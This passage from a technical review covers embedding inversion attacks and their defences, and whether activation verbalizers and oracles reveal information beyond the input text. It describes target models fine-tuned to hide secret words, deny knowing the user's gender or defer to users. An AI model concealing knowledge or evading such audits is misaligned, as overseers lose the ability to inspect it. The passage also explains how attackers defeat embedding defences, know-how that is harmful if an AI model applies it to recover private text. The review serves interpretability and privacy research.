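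If the embedding of a wrong version of a sentence has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the original's, the two embeddings are 0.14 apart. The noisy target would be closer to the wrong version only if the noise toward it exceeded 0.07, which is seven standard deviations. An attacker who embeds both candidates could therefore still pick out the original. Vec2text probably fails at this noise level because its corrector has never seen a target that no text matches exactly.

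The owner also has to add the same noise each time they store the same document. An attacker with 100 copies of one embedding, each with fresh noise, can average them and reduce $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.001.

Rounding is easier to set up, and database operators already use it to save memory. Seputis and colleagues stored each entry as one of 256 levels instead of a 32-bit number. Over the five collections, NDCG fell by at most 0.005, while BLEU fell from 36–63 to 16–27. In Chakraborttii and colleagues' test, 8-bit rounding lowered ROUGE-L only from 20.7 to 19.3, probably because rounding removes fine detail and their attack recovered little fine detail even without rounding. An attacker can also apply the same rounding to the training vectors, which neither study tried.

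### Noise aimed at chosen information

Uniform noise spoils the whole embedding to protect what may be a small part of it. Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, propose a method called SPARSE, in which the owner names a concept to protect, such as cities or symptoms. A small network compares sentences that mention the concept with copies that lack the relevant words. It learns a weight $m_i$ for each entry of the embedding, which is high if that entry helps to distinguish the two versions. The method then draws noise $z$ with density

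$$p(z) \propto \exp\!\left(-\varepsilon \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{z_i^2}{m_i + \delta}}\right), \qquad \delta = 10^{-6}.$$

Entries with high weights get more noise, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more noise overall.

This gives a form of differential privacy, which limits how much the output can reveal about which input produced it. For any two texts, the probability of a given noisy vector differs by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon D}$, where $D$ is the distance between their embeddings after dividing each entry by $\sqrt{m_i + \delta}$. Tsai and colleagues call this comparable to the guarantee for uniform noise, up to a constant. But if an entry has a weight of zero, the constant can reach $1/\sqrt{\delta} = 1{,}000$, so the guarantee provides almost no protection for differences in that entry.

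The table shows results at $\varepsilon = 10$. Leakage is the percentage of sensitive words that the attack predicts correctly.

| Measure | No defence | Uniform noise | SPARSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage, sentence-similarity data | 60.1 | 22.3 | 19.3 |
| Usefulness, same data | 74.3 | 60.7 | 65.3 |
| Leakage, financial questions | 77.4 | 35.2 | 31.6 |
| Search quality, same data | 33.6 | 21.7 | 23.5 |
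| Leakage of patients' sex, hospital notes | 88.4 | 43.4 | 28.5 |
| Leakage of diseases, hospital notes | 70.4 | 23.3 | 18.3 |

SPARSE is modestly better than uniform noise on both measures, but it still lowers search quality on the financial questions by 30%. With weaker noise ($\varepsilon = 20$), search quality recovers to 32.7, but the attack again predicts 53% of the sensitive words.

The 28.5% figure for sex reflects how often the inverter wrote the right word. An attacker could do better by guessing, which would be right about half the time.

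The measured protection also depends on the attack. On the sentence-similarity data without a defence, vec2text recovered 60% of the sensitive words and Song and Raghunathan's word predictor recovered 53%. With SPARSE, vec2text recovered 19% and the word predictor 30%, so an owner who tested only vec2text would overestimate the protection.

SPARSE also protects mainly the information the owner specifies. When Tsai and colleagues protected individual words from five categories, leakage of those words fell by 61% to 76%, but leakage of unrelated words fell by only 12% to 29%.

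### Secret keys that preserve distances

In 2024, Zhuang and colleagues proposed multiplying every query and document embedding by the same secret number $c$. This leaves the ranking of results unchanged. Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker can cancel it by rescaling each stolen vector to length 1, since

$$\frac{c\,e}{\|c\,e\|} = \frac{e}{\|e\|}$$

for any positive $c$. They didn't run an experiment on this, and the algebra makes one unnecessary for encoders such as GTR-base, whose embeddings already have length 1.

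A secret rotation is harder to cancel. The owner multiplies every vector by a secret matrix $T$ with $T^\top T = I$, and search works exactly as before because

$$(Tq)\cdot(Td) = q^\top T^\top T d = q \cdot d.$$

Chakraborttii and colleagues rotated 500 deleted embeddings with a random 768 × 768 matrix $T$. Vec2text's reconstructions from the rotated vectors had a ROUGE-L of 7.3, the same as from noise. Multiplying the vectors by $T^\top$, which undoes the rotation, raised the score to 21.5, about the same as the 20.7 for unrotated vectors.

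The result shows that $T$ must be kept secret, like a password. It protects nothing if it is stored in the server's configuration files, which is the case the paper considers. If the owner keeps $T$ off the server and rotates queries before sending them, a thief who copies only the database doesn't get $T$.

But keeping $T$ secret may not be enough. An attacker with 768 suitable pairs of texts and rotated vectors can embed the texts and solve for $T$ exactly, using the same kind of least-squares fit as ALGEN. Even without pairs, vec2vec and mini-vec2vec can align two encoders' vectors by their overall arrangement. A rotated copy of a known encoder should be an easier target than an unfamiliar encoder, because rotation does not change the arrangement.

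Any defence that keeps search accurate has a further weakness. An attacker who can submit queries through the owner's application and see similarity scores does not need the secret key, because the application applies it to each query. The attacker can guess texts and keep those that score highest, as ZSinvert does.

### Storing questions instead of documents

Feng and colleagues avoid storing document embeddings. Their method, SHAQ, uses a language model to write questions and search phrases that should lead to a document. It groups these by meaning, keeps one from each of ten groups and stores their embeddings in shuffled order. The owner uses a separate list to match each embedding to its document.

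Search quality varied more than it did with noise, with NDCG changing by between −0.075 and +0.038 depending on the collection. The index also holds ten vectors per document. A language model has to read every document first, so using an outside model would expose the text that the defence is meant to protect.

Against the defence that stores questions, Vec2text's output had an average ROUGE-1 of 27 with the original documents, compared with 40 under noise and 91 with no defence. But the stored questions have an average ROUGE-1 of only about 28 with the documents, so the attack may be recovering the questions almost perfectly. The low score may only show that the questions are worded differently from the documents.

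A question can still reveal private information. One of the paper's examples, written for a medical abstract, asks whether overexpression of the protein TSPAN7 reduces tumour burden in multiple myeloma. A similar question about a patient's file could contain the diagnosis. The ten questions written for a document together contain, on average, 65% of its tokens.

Feng and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method, its settings and the language model. This attacker recovers all the questions for one document and tries to reconstruct the document from them. ROUGE-1 rose to 34 on average, still far below 91. This is a better test than the noise defences received, although it measures wording rather than whether the attacker recovered a sensitive fact.

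### Encryption and destroyed keys

Encrypted vectors can't be inverted without the key, however good the inverter. They also can't be searched in the ordinary way, so the machine that searches them usually needs the key. Encrypting stored data therefore protects against a stolen disk or backup, but not against a provider or intruder who controls the running server.

Homomorphic encryption allows a server to compute similarities on encrypted vectors without decrypting them. It takes far more computation than comparing unencrypted vectors, and it is hard to combine with HNSW, because the server can't determine which neighbour is closest and therefore where the search should move next.

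Chakraborttii and colleagues use encryption to delete vectors. Their scheme, epoch key rotation, gives each user a separate key. When a user asks for deletion, the system encrypts that user's vectors, destroys the key and signs a record of the deletion. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors. Vec2text recovered nothing afterwards, but searches found only 90.4% of the correct top-ten results because the encrypted vectors stayed in the graph as random points. Repairing the graph would be a separate step.

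As specified, the scheme encrypts the vectors when the deletion request arrives. This works much like overwriting them with random numbers and, as the researchers acknowledge, doesn't protect copies made earlier. Yet they count the same weakness against rebuilding the index, which they list as offering no protection. Encrypting each user's vectors from the start would be more useful, because destroying the key would then make old backups unreadable too. The US standards agency NIST recommends erasure by key destruction only for data that was encrypted before it was first stored.

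The key must also be erased completely. According to the paper, SQLite, the small database in the prototype, leaves deleted keys readable in unused parts of its file. The signed record proves that the operator logged a deletion, but it can't prove that no other copy of the key exists.

The table sets each defence's cost beside its main weakness and the strongest attacker that these studies tried against it.

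| Defence | Effect on search | Main weakness | Test against an attacker who adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, $\lambda = 0.01$ | NDCG down 2% | Topics survive, and exact wording may too | None |
| 8-bit rounding | Almost none | Rough content survives | None |
| SPARSE, $\varepsilon = 10$ | Usefulness down 12% to 30% | Protects mainly the named concepts | Unclear |
| Secret scaling | None | Rescaling removes it | Algebra is enough |
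| Secret rotation | None | The matrix, or enough matched pairs, undoes it | Attacker has the matrix, and the defence fails |
| SHAQ | NDCG from −0.075 to +0.038 | Questions can state sensitive facts | Attacker knows the method, and ROUGE-1 rises from 27 to 34 |
| Encryption with a destroyed key | 90.4% of correct results | Earlier copies remain readable | Security doesn't depend on the inverter |

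### Legal status

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't mention embeddings, but it applies to information about a person whom somebody could identify by means they are reasonably likely to use. Inversion results are therefore evidence about whether a particular set of vectors is personal data, though they don't settle the question for every set. The case for treating vectors as personal data is strong for short texts about named people from a known public encoder, and weaker for long passages whose vectors the owner has rotated with a matrix they have kept secret.

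The best-known statements from European regulators concern models rather than stored vectors. In a discussion paper of July 2024, the Hamburg data-protection authority argued that storing a language model isn't processing personal data, because the weights contain none. It accepted that the GDPR can apply to an AI system's inputs and outputs. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's national authorities, was stricter. Its Opinion 28/2024 said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data is insignificant, and that authorities must judge this case by case. The same test would probably make many embeddings personal data, but the opinion doesn't cover them.

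Nikolaou and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the Hamburg view. They argue that a system that stores or transmits hidden states is in effect handling the user's text. Their search algorithm supports the technical part of this claim for anyone who has the model and the states at every position. The legal conclusion is their own, and it doesn't contradict the Hamburg authority, which was writing about weights trained on a vast number of texts, not about states that a model computes from one person's prompt.

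Chakraborttii and colleagues argue that soft deletion may breach the right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR. Their argument is plausible if the vectors are personal data, but they cite no decision by a court or regulator, and some of their legal support is weak. They cite the European Data Protection Board's Guidelines 5/2019 for a rule that erasure must be verifiable and irreversible, but those guidelines are about removing results from search engines. They also describe a 20% recovery rate as a risk threshold consistent with the Safe Harbor rule in US health privacy law, but that rule lists 18 kinds of identifier to remove and sets no recovery rate.

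Security advice on embedding inversion has developed faster than the law. In 2023, Morris and colleagues recommended that owners protect embeddings in the same way as the raw text, "technically and perhaps legally". OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, includes embedding inversion in its 2025 list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models, but its guidance isn't binding.

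## Verbalizer benchmarks that reconstructed text can solve

Unlike an attacker who inverts an activation to recover the text, a researcher studying a model usually has the text already and wants to know what the model does with it. The researcher can give the activation to a verbalizer and ask questions about it. But if the verbalizer only rebuilds the input and answers from that and its own general knowledge, the researcher learns nothing about the model that a reader of the input couldn't have worked out, even when the answers are correct.

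### How Patchscopes and LIT work

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, introduced a method that needs no training. To find out what a model's state at the word "States" encodes in a sentence about the United States, a researcher would:

1. run the model on the sentence and copy the state at "States" from one layer;
2. run a second model, usually a copy of the first, on a new prompt such as "The largest city in x";
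3. overwrite the state at "x" with the copied one and let the second model continue.

If the continuation contains "New York City", the copied state held enough information for the second model to produce that name, because nothing else from the original sentence can reach the second run. However, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out, the layers after the patch can add information, so the state may have supplied only the country.

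One of their examples shows both effects. They took the state at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" from different layers of a model and asked for a description. The first two layers gave "Country in the United Kingdom", while layer 6 gave Diana's name, her dates and her marriage to Prince Charles. The change between layers is evidence about the model because the text was the same each time, but the dates are not, since any model that recognises Diana could add them.

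In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) instead train the verbalizer, using latent interpretation tuning (LIT). Each training example combines the target model's activations on a "control prompt" with a question and an answer. For instance, the question might be how the assistant will express itself, and the answer that it will use metaphors from art and design. Barez and colleagues note that a commercial language model writes the control prompts, questions and answers. The answers describe what the prompt sets up, so a verbalizer can do well in training by recovering the prompt and answering from its text.

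LIT normally receives the activations at every position, while Patchscopes receives the activation at only one. This matters because inverters can rebuild short texts almost perfectly from all positions but only roughly from the last position alone.

### Three sources for an answer

For a target model with fixed weights $\theta$, the text $x$ determines the activation $h = f_\theta(x)$. Privileged information is what someone could learn from the activation but not from the text or by prompting the target. Because $h$ depends only on $x$ and $\theta$, this information has to come from $\theta$.

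A verbalizer's answer can draw on the input $x$, the target model's weights $\theta$ and the verbalizer's own weights. Researchers often use copies of one model as target and verbalizer, so both store nearly the same facts, and a correct answer doesn't show which model's weights supplied it. To detect information from the target's weights, a benchmark needs questions whose correct answers change when $\theta$ changes and $x$ stays the same.

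An input-only baseline checks whether a benchmark has questions that can be answered from the input text alone. It gives the verbalizer's underlying model the text instead of the activation and asks the same questions. If the baseline scores as well as the verbalizer, the benchmark doesn't require any information from the target model. The verbalizer may still have used such information, because two methods can reach the same score in different ways.

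### Answering from the text alone

In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues ran this baseline on feature extraction, a task that both earlier studies had used. The Llama and Ministral inverters come from the same paper.

A typical input is a fragment such as "supported. The iPhone 4s can also run iOS". The question is which company developed the product, and an answer counts as correct if "Apple" appears in its first 20 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with activations from layers 1 to 15.

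| Task | Questions | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 128 | 79 | 31 | 82 |
| Country a food comes from | 36 | 45 | 21 | 58 |
| Position an athlete plays | 1,344 | 66 | 41 | 59 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 1,088 | 84 | 73 | 76 |
| Company behind a product | 864 | 67 | 32 | 67 |
| Constellation of a star | 176 | 41 | 28 | 43 |
| Average of the six tasks | | 64 | 38 | 64 |

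LIT and the text-only model have the same average across tasks, but that average gives 36 questions about food as much weight as 1,344 about athletes. LIT was significantly better on the two athlete tasks, which are the largest. If every question counts equally, LIT gets 71% and the text-only model 66%. The paper's statement that neither method outperforms the baseline is therefore true only of the average across tasks. On Ministral, the text-only model was ahead under either weighting, with task averages of 68% for the text-only model, 61% for LIT and 27% for Patchscopes.

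The result shows that most of the benchmark can be solved without the target's activations. A five-point lead wouldn't by itself show that LIT reads privileged information, because LIT's training teaches it to answer briefly, which helps when only 20 tokens count.

The original Patchscopes test had this property by design. Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept only facts that the model already completed correctly within 20 tokens when given the text, so it would have passed nearly every question by reading the words. The test measured whether a single state preserves enough about its subject to be useful in a new prompt, but it didn't separate the target's contribution from the verbalizer's.

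### Answering from reconstructed text

The baseline shows that the input is enough to answer the questions, but a verbalizer doesn't receive the input. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used their inverters to reconstruct the text from layer 15 activations, then gave a language model the reconstructed text and the question, but not the activations.

With the states at all positions, this two-step method matched LIT on about half the tasks. The table shows the results for Ministral, where an ordinary instruction-tuned model read the reconstructions.

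| Task | LIT, layer 15 | Reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 80 | 86 |
| Country a food comes from | 52 | 50 |
| Position an athlete plays | 60 | 55 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 78 | 83 |
| Company behind a product | 69 | 69 |
| Constellation of a star | 40 | 67 |

The paper's tables contradict its claim that inversion "always outperforms activation verbalization" when both methods use only layer 15. LIT scores higher than inversion on athletes' positions and sports with Llama, and on positions and food with Ministral.

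The claim is closer to true for Patchscopes. When the researchers patched Llama's layer 15 into only one layer of the verbalizer, Patchscopes averaged about 10%, while answering from T5-base's reconstructions of the same single state averaged about 30%. The reconstructions often contained the wrong names, but one that mentions the right country can still be enough to answer a question about its currency.

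Li and colleagues suggest that the 20-token limit handicaps inversion because instruction-tuned models tend to be wordy. Their Ministral results don't support this, though it may be true. They also fine-tuned a reader on the LatentQA questions, with text in place of activations, which should have shortened its answers. It scored lower than the untuned reader on all six tasks, including 40% against 55% on athletes' positions.

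Zhao and colleagues, a separate group, found much the same with different questions. Their AVPO study compared LIT with their own inverter on single activations from Llama-3.1-8B. LIT answered 42% of the gist questions and 53% of the detail questions correctly. The inverter, with Llama as its decoder and before any DPO, answered 42% and 50% correctly. Patchscopes scored below 4% on both. These questions were about the input itself, so a good reconstruction was bound to help.

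Neither experiment shows that LIT rebuilds the text internally. LIT could detect "a product made by Apple" directly in the activations and get the same score. Comparing individual errors would be more informative than comparing averages. If LIT failed mainly on the questions where the reconstruction had lost the key name, that would suggest both methods depend on the same information.

### People only the target knows

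The third experiment used questions whose answers depend on the target's weights. Li and colleagues invented 72 people and gave each one a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They then fine-tuned the target model on 250 biographies and 250 interviews per person. The dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions:

- **Original.** The attributes fit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket.
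- **Shuffled.** The same names have attributes from other people. Mohammad Aziz now comes from France and likes skiing.
- **Fantasy.** Everything is made up. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and likes Zephyrball.

The target's input was only "My name is" followed by the person's name, and the verbalizer, which had not seen the biographies, had to supply an attribute. The table gives the average percentage correct over the six attributes, with Llama as both target and verbalizer.

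| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 23 | 33 |
| Shuffled | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Fantasy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LIT named the right country for 72% of people in the original version, but for 3% in the shuffled version, where the attributes no longer fit the names.

The researchers then scored LIT's answers about the shuffled target against the original attributes, which that target had never learned. LIT gave the original country 94% of the time, and teaching the target a different country made no visible difference. LIT had evidently recovered the name, or at least the origin it suggests, and answered from the usual association.

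LIT could instead be reporting a real feature of the target's state. The target began as an ordinary Llama model, which presumably also associates the name Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan. Its state after reading the name may contain that association, even if the model would answer "France" when asked. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations because both models learned the same associations before the fine-tuning.

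Patchscopes' best scores on the shuffled version, 24% for sports and 27% for board games, are probably mostly luck. Patchscopes patches a state into each of the verbalizer's 32 layers and counts the question as correct if any of the 32 continuations contains the answer. Li and colleagues gave a text-only model the same 32 attempts, and it got 19% on both attributes, even though the names are no guide to the shuffled attributes.

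### Is the missing fact in the activation?

The zeros on the fantasy version are the most striking result. The target had learned the facts, since it correctly completed sentences such as "x is from" for 50% to 92% of people, depending on the attribute. But the verbalizers received states from "My name is x", which doesn't require the model to retrieve facts such as x's favourite drink. A fact can be in a model's weights without being in a particular activation, and if these facts weren't in the activations, even a perfectly faithful verbalizer would have failed.

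Li and colleagues partly addressed this with a larger fantasy world of 200 people and at most ten possible values per attribute. They trained linear probes on the target's layer-15 states for 160 people and tested them on the other 40. They also taught the verbalizer about some of the people before training it with LIT, and tested it on people it had not learned about. Averaged over the six attributes, the probes got 25% right, LIT 24% and Patchscopes 35%.

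They conclude that a verbalizer may need training on the same kind of data as the target. That training also taught the verbalizer which answers are possible, and a guess among ten equally common values would be right 10% of the time. For Patchscopes, 32 independent guesses of this kind would include the right value 97% of the time. Its guesses aren't independent, but the comparison shows that a score of 35% means little.

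The probe results don't show whether the facts were in the states. The probes did no better than LIT, and with 40 test people, a score of 25% has a sampling margin of about 13 points. On favourite sports, the target model recalled 97% of the facts when prompted, while the probe got 25%. So if the information was present at that position and layer, it was hard to read linearly.

A fourth experiment reversed the arrangement, so that only the verbalizer had information about the fantasy world and the target was an ordinary Llama. LIT still averaged 27% and Patchscopes 37%, although the target had none of this information to report.

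| Who learned the fantasy facts | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Target only (72 people) | 0 | 0 |
| Target and verbalizer (200 people) | 24 | 35 |
| Verbalizer only (200 people) | 27 | 37 |

Li and colleagues argue that a faithful verbalizer would score zero in the last case. That holds only if the verbalizer can decline to answer, since one that always names something will sometimes guess correctly. The comparison between the last two rows is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the exact chance level. The target's knowledge of the facts did not improve the scores.

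### How much the scores can support

Small differences in these scores are unreliable. Patchscopes' average on Llama's feature extraction tasks rose from 38% to 49% when the researchers ran the same evaluations one after another instead of in parallel. Searching for the answer anywhere in the output can also count accidental matches as correct. With Ministral, Patchscopes got one fantasy question right only because the answer appeared inside a longer word.

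LIT's answers also depend on how the question is worded. Given a fragment about the New Zealand fifty-cent coin, LIT answered with the coin when asked for the country's "official currency" but with the New Zealand dollar when asked for its "monetary unit". When the question included the claim that the currency must be the shekel, LIT's answer agreed. Across the tasks, harmless rewording lowered LIT's accuracy by about 4 points on average.

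The models are also small by current standards, with about 8 billion parameters, and the LIT verbalizers were trained on one dataset. Larger verbalizers might read activations better, but they would also store more knowledge from training, making it harder to tell where their answers come from.

A high score on feature extraction can't show that a verbalizer reads the target's concepts, because the input text is enough to get that score. In the PersonaQA tests, these verbalizers didn't report facts stored only in the target, but that doesn't rule out verbalizers reading more than the input under other conditions.

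One of Li and colleagues' additional tests, however, suggests that the verbalizer drew partly on the target's knowledge, not only on the input text. The target, trained on the shuffled version, read a list of attributes ending in "Their name is", and the verbalizer had to name the person. The verbalizer had learned the original version, so the attributes should have misled it. At layer 31, its answer contained part of the correct name 14% of the time, compared with 0% when both models had learned the original version. It never produced a full name.

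The researchers explain that the target was already about to write the first name, and that a closely related verbalizer finished the computation. That seems right. Prompting the target would have revealed the same name, so the information wasn't privileged. But the name wasn't in the input either, so reconstructing the text can't account for the result.

Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* reports that other verbalizers have uncovered secrets planted in a model by fine-tuning. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the same text led to three different answers when three differently fine-tuned models processed it. An input-only baseline could not distinguish these cases because its input would be identical in all three.

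## Tests for information that is not in the input text

In the first PersonaQA tests, verbalizers couldn't report facts that only the target model had learned. In December 2025, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues got better results with verbalizers that they trained on larger and more varied data and called activation oracles.

### Training an activation oracle

An activation oracle is a copy of the target model with a LoRA adapter. Its prompt contains a layer number, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question such as whether the text is positive. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation $v_i$ to the state $h_i$ at its placeholder, scaled to the same length:

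$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}.$$

The scaling lets one oracle accept activations from different layers, and even differences between two activations. The training data contain about a million examples.

| Training task | Examples | What the oracle has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | The tokens just before or just after the activations, in web pages and chats |
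| Classification | 336,000 | Yes or no, for example on whether a statement is true |
| System prompts | 64,000 | Answers to questions from the LatentQA dataset |

Context prediction trains the oracle extensively to reconstruct text. Producing the tokens before an activation is a form of inversion, and an oracle can produce the tokens after it by reconstructing the earlier text and continuing it. Karvonen and colleagues never ask for the tokens at the positions whose activations they supply, but inversion is still possible because a hidden state also carries information about earlier tokens. They acknowledge that an oracle given every position can solve many of the classification tasks by reconstructing the text, so two-thirds of the classification examples supply only one activation.

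### Facts and secrets from fine-tuning

To show that oracles can do more than reconstruct text, Karvonen and colleagues tested them on fine-tuned models. They trained each oracle only on the original model's activations, then applied it to the fine-tuned copies, which had learned something new.

| What the oracle had to find | Target | Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret word | Gemma-2-9B | 21% | 4% for the best earlier interpretability method |
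| The user's gender, as the model assumes it | Gemma-2-9B | 97% | About 50% for guessing |
| A hidden instruction | Llama-3.3-70B | 59% | 52% for the best earlier interpretability method |
| A fictional person's attributes | Three open models | About 14% | About 5% for an untrained oracle |
| The same | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 35% | Similar for oracles with less training data |

The secret-word models play Taboo, a game in which they give hints about a word but never say it. The researchers told each model to say its word, took activations from that prompt, and asked the oracle what the word was. The word isn't in the prompt, so reconstructing the prompt wouldn't reveal it. The same is true of the user's gender, which these models learned during fine-tuning and deny knowing.

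The hidden-instruction test is weaker evidence because the prompt contains the instruction in base64, a standard encoding that anyone can reverse, although the paper states that nobody could recover any of these secrets from the prompt alone. The oracle may have read the target's decoded version, or recovered the encoded string and decoded it. This was also the task on which ordinary prompting beat the oracle, so the information wasn't privileged.

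For the test on fictional people, the researchers built their own version of PersonaQA with 100 people and shuffled attributes. Often only three to five people shared a given value, so always giving the same common answer would usually score a few percent. A score of 14% therefore suggests that the oracles read something from the target's weights. Running the same oracles on the original model, which never learned these facts, would be a better control than an untrained oracle.

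A fifth test used six models fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same ten tokens, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and gave the oracle the differences. Because the text was identical, any difference came from the weights. An auditing agent that read the oracle's descriptions scored 2 out of 5 on average, the score for identifying the topic of the fine-tuning. An earlier method scored the same. Higher scores required noticing that the model was misaligned, but only one of the six clearly gave misaligned answers on other topics.

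A correct answer can also go beyond what the target has inferred. A summary on Anthropic's alignment blog gives the example of a model that represents several clues about a user but hasn't inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle could combine the clues itself and report a belief that the target doesn't hold.

### Questions about ordinary reasoning

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the released oracles on models without planted secrets. They mostly used Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

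One test was whether the oracle could predict the number the model was about to produce for an arithmetic problem. The oracle answered "the number 10" whether the right answer was −8,369 or 138. The test didn't cover whether the right number was among the oracle's other likely answers.

One test measured whether the oracle could detect Qwen deferring to the user. It used prompts on which Qwen changes its answer when the user states a preference, although its written reasoning never mentions that preference. The set contained ten prompts with a stated preference and ten without. The oracle reached an AUC of 0.60, and a probe reached 0.77 on its own training data. AUC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. If the AUC was computed from 20 cases, its standard error is about 0.13, so the oracle's score is compatible with both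 chance and a useful signal.

In one test, researchers removed a necessary fact from a puzzle, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool, and asked the oracle whether the model lacked information. They then inserted identical neutral phrases into the reasoning for the complete and incomplete versions. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases and never named the missing fact. Without a probe on the states at those phrases, we can't tell whether the states encoded that a fact was missing.

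Reasoning models often write "Wait" and recheck a step. The oracle explained this change of course at 2,300 such points, and about 10% of its explanations were correct and specific. About 5% remained after Jakkli and colleagues removed those that a language model could give from the preceding text.

They tested the last group of explanations by editing the earlier reasoning without changing the tokens that supplied the activations. In one case, the model had checked that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and the oracle's answer mentioned algebraic identities. After the edit, the model checked only the last digit, and the oracle's answer described the model as unsure about the rest of the number. This answer appears to match the model's state, but the oracle could have drawn it from the words "units digit", which came just before the activations. The oracle updated its answer correctly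 for eight of the 15 edits, and all eight answers repeated a nearby keyword.

The oracle's answers can also come from its own training. Qwen models avoid some topics that are politically sensitive in China, and Jakkli and colleagues hoped to use the oracle to recover information that the target left out of its answers. But the oracle was also a fine-tuned Qwen, and on some prompts it revealed more with no activations, apparently because the fine-tuning had weakened its own censorship.

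Many answers were too general to check. A language model judged 49% of 77 responses vague, including one that said the target model was uncertain about its initial calculation. Other answers were clearly made up. While the target worked on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle described uncertainty about the number of fish in a pond and mentioned eggs laid by hens.

The oracles did better in a few tests. They detected a weak steering vector for pirate-like speech before the generated text visibly changed. When choosing among four explanations for a change of course, they picked the right one 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a model that was given only the tokens. But that test had 15 questions, so the difference is three answers.

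Inverting nearby text can't help an oracle pass the tests on numbers, deference and missing facts, but inverting the whole prompt could. The arithmetic problem, the user's preference and the incomplete puzzle are all in the prompt, so an oracle that reconstructed it and reasoned well could pass every test. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a later version of the study, therefore goes too far in describing these as tests where text inversion can't help. The oracle's failure shows that it couldn't both reconstruct the prompt from these activations and reason well about it, but success wouldn't have shown that it read anything beyond the input.

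### AObench and better training

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) introduces AObench, a suite of 11 tests meant to exclude questions an oracle could answer from reconstructed text. The most direct test gives the oracle activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ. In other tests, the oracle must name a secret word or predict the answer the model would give to an exam question if its reasoning were stopped midway.

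Reconstructing the input text would still help an oracle on AObench, because the benchmark also scores whether the oracle names the right subject area and describes the reasoning specifically. A high overall score therefore partly measures usefulness.

The researchers changed the training in four ways:

- **New questions.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations.
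- **The target's own text.** For context prediction, they replaced web pages with text that the target had generated.
- **More layers.** They supplied activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one.
- **Stronger input.** They doubled the size of the added activations.

| Training | AObench score (0 is chance) |
|---|---|
| Original recipe | 0.244 |
| Only the target's own text added | 0.274 |
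| Only the new questions added | 0.310 |
| All four changes | 0.435 |

Bauer and colleagues describe the gains in capability as marginal but those in usability as substantial. Answers became more specific and contained fewer invented details. The new questions produced the largest single gain. This suggests that the original training taught oracles to rely on text, although better-written questions might have helped for other reasons.

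They also disagree with the earlier result on deference to the user. On a similar task, the original oracle got only 50% of yes-or-no answers right because it nearly always answered "No", but its AUC was 0.83 when they compared its scores for "Yes" and "No". They attribute Jakkli and colleagues' result to the same bias. But Jakkli and colleagues had already reported AUCs, so the choice of measure explains the gap only if those AUCs came from the final yes-or-no answers. The 0.83 also needs to be compared with the AUC of a model that reads the same reasoning as text.

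Repeated sampling reduces invented answers without new training. When Bauer and colleagues asked for the secret word ten times and kept only answers on which at least eight samples agreed, accuracy rose from 47% to 94%, but only 19% of cases remained. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways to estimate confidence and found that agreement over 20 samples worked best for free-text answers. Agreement doesn't detect input reconstruction, though, since every sample may recover the same words from the input.

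### What each control rules out

The simplest control is the input-only baseline from the last section. If it fails where the oracle succeeds, the answer may be hard to get from the input text, or the question may be poorly worded. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) addresses the wording problem by asking the target for each hidden attribute in 32 different ways.

A stronger baseline is a model trained on the same questions as the oracle but given the preceding text instead of the activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this early in their project, and it did about as well as the oracle, though they were too unsure of the result to offer it as strong evidence. The baseline is a copy of the target model, so it can compute much the same activations from the text. If it always matched the oracle, an oracle would add little for someone who monitors an unmodified model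 and can read its text, though it could still show which position or layer holds the information. The comparison also doesn't show whether an oracle helps with a fine-tuned target, whose activations the baseline can't compute.

A baseline that inverts the activations and then answers from the reconstructed text more closely imitates an oracle that relies on text, because both start from the same vectors. An oracle that outperforms this baseline has used something that the inverter didn't recover. That may still be text, because inverters recover little exact wording from a single activation. A tie is ambiguous, as it was for LIT.

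*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* runs one text through several fine-tuned models. This is the only control here that rules out the input text as the source of the information. It doesn't show that the target model was using the information while processing the text, because fine-tuning may leave a constant trace in every activation.

Researchers can also take the activations before the answer appears in the text. This prevents the oracle from copying the answer, but a language model can often predict what comes next from the earlier text, so the control needs a text-only model that attempts the same prediction. In the arithmetic test, the oracle failed to predict the answer, so this comparison was unnecessary.

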